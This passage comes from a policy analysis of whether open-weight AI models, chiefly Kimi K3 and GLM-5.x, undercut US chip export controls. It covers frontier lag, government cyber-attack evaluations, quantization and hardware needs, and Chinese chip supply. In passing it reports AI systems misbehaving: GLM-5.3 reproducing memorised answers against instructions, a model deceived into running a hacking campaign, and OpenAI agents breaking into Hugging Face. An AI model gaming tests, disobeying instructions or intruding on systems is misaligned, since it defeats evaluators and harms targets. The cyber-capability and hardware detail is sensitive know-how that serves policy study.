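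Kratsios alleged that Moonshot both acquired GB300 servers and rented time on somebody else's in Thailand. A company with its headquarters in China needed a licence to acquire these servers anywhere in the world, but as of July 2026 BIS had not yet issued its rule on rented chips. If Moonshot only rented, it may have broken no export rule.

Each explanation would mean that a different control fell short. If Moonshot relied on smuggled servers, K3 shows that enforcement failed, but not much about what a developer can do with permitted chips. If it rented servers, it used a gap that BIS has since tried to close. If much of K3's ability came from distillation, Moonshot got it through a hosted model, which chip controls don't cover. And if Interconnects is right, K3's ability came mostly from good engineering, which is the hardest of these for Washington to control.

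## How far smaller and open models trail the frontier

Regardless of how Moonshot built Kimi K3, the model undermines export controls only if it came out soon after the closed models it resembles. The third premise of the circumvention argument concerns this lag, the time an open or small model takes to match a frontier model's ability. In 2026 the best open models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones on most measures. Models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card were probably ten months to a year behind, although researchers have measured that lag less often.

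### The best open model against the best closed one

The best open model trailed the best model in the world by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). Edwards and Emberson compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, they took the highest-scoring open model available and measured the time since the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better.

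Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Going by the scores alone, K2.6 was five months behind at release, and its lag grew by a day each day until someone released a better open model.

Epoch's average is shorter than that because of how Epoch handles uncertainty. ECI scores have margins of error of several points, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. This threshold favours the open model, especially when scores are noisy. When they required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

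They also measured the gap in ability on any given day, which averaged 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11). That is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch previously estimated an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, which suggests that it has grown slightly. But Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. That range came from different comparisons, so the three figures don't form a trend.

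### Models that fit on a gaming card

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of short summaries, models that run on a single consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. That estimate dates from August 2025, and Epoch does not seem to have updated it.

The ECI data allow a rough check. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters, slightly more than a typical small model, but fits on a high-end gaming card when compressed. It scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 in April 2025, so the small model was at least ten months behind. It was nearly 12 points below the best closed model at the time, while the best open model was about 8 points below.

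Small models also trail large open ones. Alibaba's own Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, had scored 145.8 in July 2025, so the smaller model took seven months to roughly match it. These comparisons rely on one small model, whose score has a margin of error about ten points wide. Many small models have no ECI score because too few people have run them on the necessary benchmarks. These include Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the most obvious candidates for running on a laptop.

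### Ability per parameter

In December 2024 Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed a "densing law" to describe how quickly small models improve. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

where the effective parameters are the size of a reference model that would do equally well on the same benchmarks. If a model with 3 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 2. Among the open models that Xiao and colleagues tested, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. In the version they published in a journal the following year, the doubling time had lengthened slightly, to about 3.5 months.

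At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given ability falls by about 90 per cent a year. Kimi K3 is 93 times the size of a 30-billion-parameter model, or 6.5 doublings, so a model of that smaller size would match K3 after about 23 months. But if K3 uses the same share of its parameters per token as DeepSeek-V3, only about 154 billion are active at a time, and the smaller model would match it after just over eight months. The law is little help in choosing between the two figures, and the choice probably depends on whether the task needs reasoning or stored facts.

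Epoch's scores suggest that the trend has continued. In June 2024, Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 scored slightly higher than a 34-billion-parameter model from the previous November, which implies a doubling time of four months. The two Qwen models imply about two and a half months. Other pairs would give faster or slower rates, so these figures show only that small models were still improving quickly in early 2026.

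### Why test scores may flatter open models

A densing law based on benchmarks is also subject to their flaws. Edwards and Emberson give two reasons why their four-month estimate of the gap may be too short. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading closed developers also keep some of their best models for internal use, so Epoch cannot score them.

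The estimated lag can depend on which tests are used. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, scored as well on a popular index of public benchmarks as GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. CAISI, the American government's testing unit, found in its own evaluations that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which had come out in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2. Even on the public index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 when the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

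A model may also score well because it remembers the answers from its training. The security company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that memorised code contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Closed models have also relied on memory in such tests, so memorisation inflates the scores of both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily distort the lag between them.

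A more basic limitation of small models is that they can store fewer facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. By that measure, a 30-billion-parameter model can hold about 7.5 gigabytes of facts, and a model the size of K3 about 700 gigabytes. A small model can look up facts, but if it makes one up instead, a user who doesn't know which facts it lacks may not notice.

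Long tasks also expose weaknesses that short tests miss. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it got only as far as a model from nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models even then.

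UK AISI puts less weight on the long tasks because it has fewer of them and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of its plan. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. An attacker who spent months working with one model might get better results.

### The July 2026 tests of Kimi K3

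Cyberattack is the best measured of the abilities that American officials have cited as reasons for controls. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used two tests, the 32-step network attack and Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack on each.

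| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws exploited as far as full code execution | not stated | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | not stated | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

(The 76 per cent comes from the news site The Decoder, since the official text gives it only in a chart.)

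Full code execution is the most serious outcome, because it lets an attacker take over the target. K3 never achieved it, so its score of 32 per cent reflects only partial progress. That might save time for an expert who can finish the work, but is of little use to an amateur. The closed models' advantage is therefore much larger than the gap between the scores of 32 and 76 per cent.

The network attack result is less clear because K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The average step reached is a steadier measure, and it puts K3 about a third of the way from GLM-5.2 to the leaders. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a path through it.

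The closed models achieved these results with their safeguards off, but the public normally gets them with safeguards on. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The weaker K3 may therefore have been more useful to someone who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards.

Irregular's separate evaluation, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, reached a similar conclusion. Kimi K3 handled long tasks more reliably than GLM-5.2 and recovered better from mistakes, but it solved none of the tasks in Irregular's hardest set.

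### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

The July results were soon out of date. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

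Researchers disagree about how close GLM-5.3 came to the frontier. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, compare it to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that startled security specialists in April. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, Lee and Barry (2026) use Epoch AI's separate cyber index and place GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of about February, before Mythos Preview existed. The difference is large, because Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend by Epoch AI's calculation from about fifteen benchmarks. GLM-5.3 may well do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, but less well.

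Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. The company said it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed comparably on three new simulated networks. Within six months of the Commerce Department's order on Mythos 5, anyone could download a Chinese model that performed about as well on these tests.

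The new networks were harder than the one K3 had faced. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

- On a small corporate network with antivirus software and other standard protections, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two.
- On a version where the model started outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never finished, though its average performance was comparable.
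- On a well-secured network with no known weaknesses, both failed in all 12 attempts.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. The model refused none of the tasks, so nobody had to remove its safeguards. With so few attempts, UK AISI cannot rule out modest differences between the two models. It did not test exploit development, where K3 was weakest in July and where Anthropic claims its biggest lead. The networks again had no active defenders.

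In 2025, UK AISI measured a gap of six to ten months between open and frontier models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, so the institute concludes that the gap has broadly held.

None of these tests covered a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The Qwen comparison suggests that small models trail large open ones by about seven months in general ability. If the lag is the same for hacking, a small model would match Mythos 5's hacking ability around the middle of 2027. This date also depends on small models learning to sustain long attacks, which nobody has shown they can do.

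### Biology

UK AISI warns against generalizing from its cyber results to other dangers, and no one seems to have published a comparable estimate of the lag for biological weapons. Biological capability is harder to test directly because evaluators cannot have a model make a pathogen the way they can have it attack a simulated network.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open model, in August 2025, it tried to establish how dangerous further training could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed model from four months earlier that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of risk. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open models then available.

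This was the developer's own assessment of a product it wanted to release, and the comparison is now out of date. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating some of its closed models as "High" in biology as a precaution, and it gave GPT-5 the same rating the next month. By April 2026, an open model, Kimi K2.6, had passed GPT-5 on Epoch's general index. That doesn't prove K2.6 is as good at biology, but we can no longer safely assume that open models are worse than o3. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models in its comparison.

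Specialised models can be much smaller. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. Black and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, found that further training restored some of the missing predictive ability in a 7-billion-parameter version. The restored ability was modest and far short of what designing a weapon would require. Still, leaving out the data did not fully protect the model, and Evo 2 would fall far below any general compute or size threshold.

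### Attackers who already use open models

For most of 2026 the evidence of danger came from tests, but in November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described real attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, with attackers combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The methods were familiar, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

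Price may explain part of the appeal of open models. When UK AISI ran its 32-step network attack, one attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Claude. The lower price helps only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds, which is more likely against a poorly maintained network than against AISI's test network.

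Attackers can also use hosted models. In the best-documented case of an AI-run attack, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a state-sponsored group used Anthropic's hosted model. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group deceived the model into believing it was testing defences, then delegated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work to it. The group attacked about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic could detect the campaign because the model ran on its service. It could not have monitored a downloaded model in the same way, so publicly known cases may underrepresent attacks that use open models.

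Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the campaigns seen so far exploited old weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Such attacks don't require a model near the frontier, so a lag of a few months makes little difference.

### How much time defenders need

How much a lag helps defenders depends on how they use it. UK AISI calls it preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, and Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, so the defenders had less than five months before the release of a model that Anthropic considers similar to Mythos Preview. If Epoch's lower estimate of GLM-5.3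 is right, they had longer.

After a software flaw is found, the maker has to write and distribute a fix, and users have to install it. Suppose the fix reaches half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months. After a lag of four months, 25 per cent are still vulnerable, and after seven months 9 per cent are. If it takes a year to reach half of them instead, as might happen with hospital equipment or factory controls, 79 per cent are still vulnerable after four months and 67 per cent after seven. It would take more than three years for the figure to fall below 10 per cent.

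The 2026 lags between frontier and open models give a browser company useful time to fix flaws, because it can update its users automatically. They are of almost no use to a hospital with machines it cannot easily switch off, and even a year's lag would not help it much. The hospital needs protection that doesn't depend on fixing every flaw, such as keeping its equipment off the internet.

Defenders' head start also helps more with old flaws than with new ones. Once capable open models exist, attackers can use them to find the flaw behind any published fix. *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser, whose developers publish fixes in its source code before users receive them. The model produced working attacks for six releases for about $1,000 each. Against such attacks, defenders have only the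 days or weeks between publishing a fix and delivering it, no matter how far open models lag behind the frontier.

The lag is less useful if defenders cannot use the better models, as happened when the June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Open models can fill such gaps. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that works once can protect millions of others. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The arithmetic above supports Papadatos on hospitals and Delangue on browsers.

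A column on Lawfare was premature in arguing in June that open models had already made the debate over access to Mythos moot. A month later, K3 failed to complete a single exploit on ExploitBench. By December, the column's claim was much closer to the truth for attacks on ordinary corporate networks.

A lag of four to seven months is an advantage for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, even if nobody uses the time to fix anything. But comparing release dates cannot show how much of the lag is due to export controls, because closed developers also keep their methods secret and spend more money, and open developers sometimes delay publication. The length of the lag therefore does not prove that the chip controls worked or failed.

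The next test of the lag is how soon open models can take over a well-secured network, which is a more serious ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models have already done this in every run they completed, on a network that neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could take over. UK AISI expects open models to match, during 2027, the closed frontier of December 2026, Faisal reports. Organisations that have relied on good basic security therefore have perhaps six months to a year to find out whether it will still be enough.

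## Whether running open models needs controlled chips

An open model that matches the frontier soon enough gets around the chip controls only if people can run it on hardware the controls don't cover. This fourth premise of the circumvention argument is true of small models, which run on gaming cards and laptops. It is partly true of the largest open models. A determined person can run one copy without a controlled chip, but running thousands of copies or training the next model takes many fast chips.

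### Memory and quantization

A machine that runs a model normally has to hold all its weights in memory. The memory they take up, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per weight / 8

because a byte is eight bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits per weight in training, so a 30-billion-parameter model starts out at 60 gigabytes, too large for any gaming card.

Quantization rounds the weights so that each needs fewer bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, for instance the whole numbers from −8 to 7. The software chooses a step size for each small group of weights, say 0.04, and replaces each weight with the nearest whole number of steps. A weight of 0.137 is 3.4 steps, so the software stores a 3, and the model later uses 3 × 0.04 = 0.12. The rounding errors partly cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products, so rounding to four bits usually reduces the model's ability only slightly.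 Rounding to two or three bits tends to do much more damage.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

Nvidia's 4090D, a gaming card slowed down slightly for China, has 24 gigabytes of memory. A 30-billion-parameter model at four bits takes up 15 gigabytes, leaving 9 for the record of the conversation. Four-bit weights are also quicker to read than 16-bit ones. The card's memory delivers about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so the card can generate up to 67 tokens a second for one user, as many as an H20 can with the same model at 16 bits.

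Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of ten H200s, which have 141 gigabytes each. The file Moonshot published is larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to AMD, because every group of 32 weights also needs a scale and some parts of the model keep 16 bits per weight. Holding the file takes twelve H200s, which in practice means two servers, since a standard server has eight.

Moonshot has already quantized K3 to a quarter of its size, so nobody else can get the same reduction by quantizing it again. According to Nvidia's description of the model, Moonshot used 4-bit weights from fine-tuning onwards so that K3 learned to work with the rounding. Even at two bits per weight, K3 would take up 700 gigabytes.

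### What it takes to run Kimi K3

A user who installed K3 on two servers with eight H200s each posted the results on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. The model took 13 minutes to start. It generated 16.8 tokens a second for a single request and 147 a second in total for 54 simultaneous requests, and the total was still rising at that point. AMD ran K3 on eight of its MI355X chips, which exceed both limits for case-by-case review of exports to China.

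K3 doesn't strictly need such chips, though. The main obstacle is memory, and some ordinary desktop computers have plenty. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop Mac with 512 gigabytes for roughly $10,000, and four of them could hold K3. If the model uses 154 billion parameters per token, as earlier sections assumed, the Macs have to read 77 gigabytes for each token. At about 800 gigabytes a second, they could generate about ten tokens a second, though this is calculated rather than tested. Long documents would be very slow to process. But a criminal gang could afford four Macs for about $40,000 and run a usable copy of K3 on them without data-centre chips.

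Four Macs running one of the largest open models would serve roughly one person. The largest models therefore weaken the chip controls much less than small ones, which can run on millions of machines that people already own.

### Fraud and disinformation on old hardware

In *Small models, big threats* (January 2026), Prateek Puri of the research organisation RAND examined what people could do with small models on uncontrolled hardware. He began with the scores of more than 5,000 open models on a public leaderboard, averaged over six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that beat a given average score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes. By this measure, the size needed to score 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year, close to the rate the "densing law" implies.

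He then estimated the computation needed for four campaigns based on real cases:

- **Fraudulent emails:** about ten messages to each of 1,000 employees over a few weeks, modelled on a 2015 fraud that cost the American company Ubiquiti more than $46 million.
- **Political disinformation:** 50,000 to 100,000 posts, the scale of a network of 13,000 automated Twitter accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum.
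- **Voice cloning:** a telephone conversation in an imitation of somebody's voice, with each reply ready within one or two seconds.
- **Sexual blackmail:** roughly 100,000 fake nude images over two or three months.

Puri measured how much processing and memory traffic several open models needed on a V100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia introduced in 2017. He repeated the calculation for different message lengths, deadlines and model sizes up to 30 billion parameters. He raised the upper estimates tenfold to allow for work he had left out, such as researching the victims. Ten V100s would provide more capacity than the upper estimate for every campaign. A V100 has a TPP of about 2,000, well below the threshold for a licence, and Puri says ten of them would cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

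The arithmetic above supports the same conclusion. The disinformation campaign needs at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or ten million tokens. A 4090D running a 30-billion-parameter model at its maximum speed would generate them in under two days, one post at a time.

The tenfold fall in size is less certain than it looks. The web sources in Puri's paper date from May 2025 or earlier, so "the past year" is probably 2024–25. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52 per cent, and Puri accepts that developers may have tuned their models to such tests.

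He also assumes that models below 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, though he admits nobody has fully proved this. His evidence on persuasion is decent. He cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group and as persuasive as many larger models. But writing was probably never the hard part of these crimes. The email simulation assumes that the fraudsters already control the company accounts they write from, and the disinformation campaign needed thousands of working Twitter accounts. The number of posts also doesn't measure how many votes they changed.

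The campaigns also differ from the dangers that led BIS to control chips, mainly advanced weapons, military AI and serious cyberattacks. Puri makes a strong case that chip controls cannot stop people from using small models for fraud. But among open models, very large ones like K3 have done best at attacking a whole company network.

### Why lower chip thresholds would hit lawful users first

If ten V100s are enough, BIS could in theory lower its thresholds to cover the V100. Puri tested this idea by estimating the computation in five ordinary business and research tasks. The table compares them with his disinformation example, whose computation is calculated here using the usual two operations per parameter per token.

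| Task | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a 20-person call centre for a day | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a 1,000-person company's email for a day | 10^14 to 10^15 |
| **Disinformation campaign** | **10^16 to 6 × 10^17** |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training a recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

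Puri concludes that every lawful task needs more computation than any of the campaigns. That seems too strong, because by this calculation the disinformation campaign needs more than the two smallest tasks. One of those two, email screening, looks too small because of an error. A thousand employees who each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens receive ten million tokens in total, not the 800,000 in the paper, so screening takes about 10^16 operations. But the policy conclusion doesn't depend on Puri's stronger claim. The campaign falls in the middle of the range of ordinary work, so any threshold low enough to stop it would also stop the lawful tasks that need more computation.

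Chip thresholds also limit speed, which matters more to lawful users than to most criminals. A self-driving car has to recognise a pedestrian immediately, and a company that screens email has to keep up with its customers' messages. Someone with two weeks to generate 100,000 posts can use a card several times slower than the 4090D. Among the criminal uses, only voice cloning needs quick answers, and a good gaming card can generate the 30 tokens per second it requires.

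A threshold at the V100's level would cover many consumer gaming cards. Manufacturers would lose those sales at once, and universities and small companies abroad would have to apply for licences. Puri adds that such a rule would strain relations with other countries and obstruct joint research. A fraudster could still buy a second-hand card or use the one already in their computer, and the rule wouldn't affect criminals in the United States, who can buy cards domestically.

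### One user and ten thousand agents

Puri accepts that limits on computing power still help against some threats, such as drone swarms and mass surveillance, that are more dangerous at larger scale. For those uses, the number of copies of a model matters as much as its quality.

A person can run K3 on two servers, but a state that wanted 10,000 K3 agents to probe foreign computer networks day and night would need many more. In the test on Moonshot's page, 16 H200s served 54 requests at once, at about 235,000 tokens a day for each request. On those figures, the state would need 186 such installations, with just under 3,000 H200s in total. At two dollars per chip-hour, they would cost about $140,000 a day, which is cheap for a state. But their combined TPP would be 47 million, about four times the level at which renting out American chips to Chinese companies now requires a licence.

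This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the true requirement might be 300 chips, well below the rental threshold, or 30,000. The user had not tuned the servers for high volume, and a professional team would get much more output from them. But the test used answers of only 512 tokens, and agents keep long records of what they have tried. The servers had room for about 309,000 tokens of such records across all 54 requests, or fewer than 6,000 each.

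The number of chips also determines how much computation each answer gets and how soon it arrives. If an attack needs a thousand attempts of 100,000 tokens each, the person with two servers waits about eight days for the results. The state can run five or six attempts at once on each of its 186 installations and get the results in four or five hours.

Training a model takes much more computing power than running one. If K3 took 2.8 × 10^25 operations, the state's 3,000 chips would need about nine months to train it, and they couldn't run any agents during that time. A single 4090D would need some 7,500 years. Once a model is published, others can use it without training it themselves, but someone still has to train each new model. Chip controls may therefore slow the supply of future open models, even though they can't affect the existing ones.

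### Shortages at Chinese developers

Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage for years, and there is fairly good evidence that it affects their models. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. That December, DeepSeek wrote in its technical report on V3.2 that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

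The shortage reached customers in July 2026, when Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions to K3. Many users also found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). The shortage was of chips for running a finished model, a use the early controls hardly tried to prevent.

Moonshot's chip shortage limited the use of K3 only briefly. Once the weights were public, any company with enough chips could host the model, including American cloud companies, which face no export controls at home. A customer in Berlin could then go to another supplier, though Moonshot lost revenue that it might have spent on its next model.

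The most direct evidence on training comes from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. The November rule on rented chips could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

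If these accounts are right, the lag between open and closed models could soon grow. But this is a forecast, because the rule had been in force for only a week when the story came out. Also, two different obstacles are delaying GLM-5.5.

Z.ai's response also shows how a chip shortage can undermine the controls. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which extends a 750-billion-parameter model that the company already had. According to Z.ai, changes to the architecture let GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Companies often make such claims about their own products, but if this one is true, a model comparable to K3 would take up about 375 gigabytes at four bits, and anyone with the weights could run it on three H200s instead of twelve, or on one of the large Macs. Developers who are short of chips have good reason to look for such designs, which also make open models easier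 to run outside the controls.

Computing power used to run models may also help develop new ones. Rhodium Group describes the debate over "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build the next generation of AI. A laboratory that can run a hundred thousand capable agents for research has an advantage over one that can run five thousand, even if both have the same model. Rhodium associates this concern with Anthropic and many advocates of tighter controls. It estimates that if the United States instead let Chinese companies rent computing power through American cloud providers, the American advantage in computing power would shrink from sevenfold in 2027 to fivefold or threefold by 2030.

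### How far Chinese chips can fill the gap

This assumes Chinese companies cannot get enough chips elsewhere, which becomes less true as Huawei and others expand. Experts interviewed for Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say tighter American controls reduce access to chips in the short term but give China more reason to develop its own.

Chinese chips are already selling well at home. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), an investor's blog post that cites the market research firm IDC, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up 86 per cent on a year earlier. Nvidia shipped 678,000, down 44 per cent. These figures count chips of very different power as equal, so they are a poor measure of who supplies more computing.

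In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) make that comparison for the two companies' worldwide production. Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of an H100 and a seventh that of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. Combined with the difference in speed, this means Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

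They think Huawei will almost certainly not catch up with Nvidia by 2030 and will remain about four years behind. Its manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because the United States restricts sales to China of the machines that print the densest chips. Huawei plans to compensate with larger chips, lower-precision arithmetic and systems that link 8,192 chips. It also wants to stack layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030, about two years after Nvidia's reportedly will.

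Running a finished model is much easier for Huawei than training one. Tao reports that widely used open-source software already supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several Ascend systems. He quotes Chinese analysts who expect the halt in H200 shipments to push more companies towards domestic chips for running models. One of them expects the gap between the best American and Chinese models to last "quite some time", because large training clusters are expensive. Tao writes for a Chinese state newspaper, so the prediction of a lasting gap is more credible than the optimism about domestic chips.

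Huawei already produces enough chips to run the 10,000 agents in the example, if the state gives them priority. A year's production has the computing power of about 750,000 H100s, and the agents need the equivalent of 3,000, or at worst 30,000. Chip controls cannot deny the Chinese government a few thousand copies of K3, but they can still make those copies compete for chips with everything else that China wants to run and train.

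That pressure will ease even if Huawei never closes the gap. A company four years behind Nvidia would produce as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia does in 2026, equal to about 21 million H100s. The United States would keep its advantage in training new models, but China could run some 70 million copies of K3 on one year's chips at the speeds measured on the H200 servers.

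## Whether governments should restrict the release of open weights

Chip controls may delay the next open model, but once a developer has trained one, only a restriction on publication can stop it from releasing the weights. The United States has so far chosen not to impose one. In a July 2024 report to President Biden, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict powerful open-weight models for now, but to keep collecting evidence about their risks and be ready to act on it.

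The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models as a national interest. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that the plan also called for stronger enforcement of the controls on computing power. Under the plan, American developers were to release their models openly while the government kept rivals from getting the chips to train their own.

When NTIA named developers that published weights, its examples were all American or European, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open models were Chinese by September 2026, and lists GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. An American restriction would have applied to most of the leading open developers in 2024, but it would not apply to most of them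 today.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm people could do with the model beyond what they could already do with search engines, textbooks, closed models and other open models. NTIA used this measure, and it is the right one for deciding whether a particular ban would prevent any harm. But under this measure, the danger of publishing a model depends on what other developers have published.

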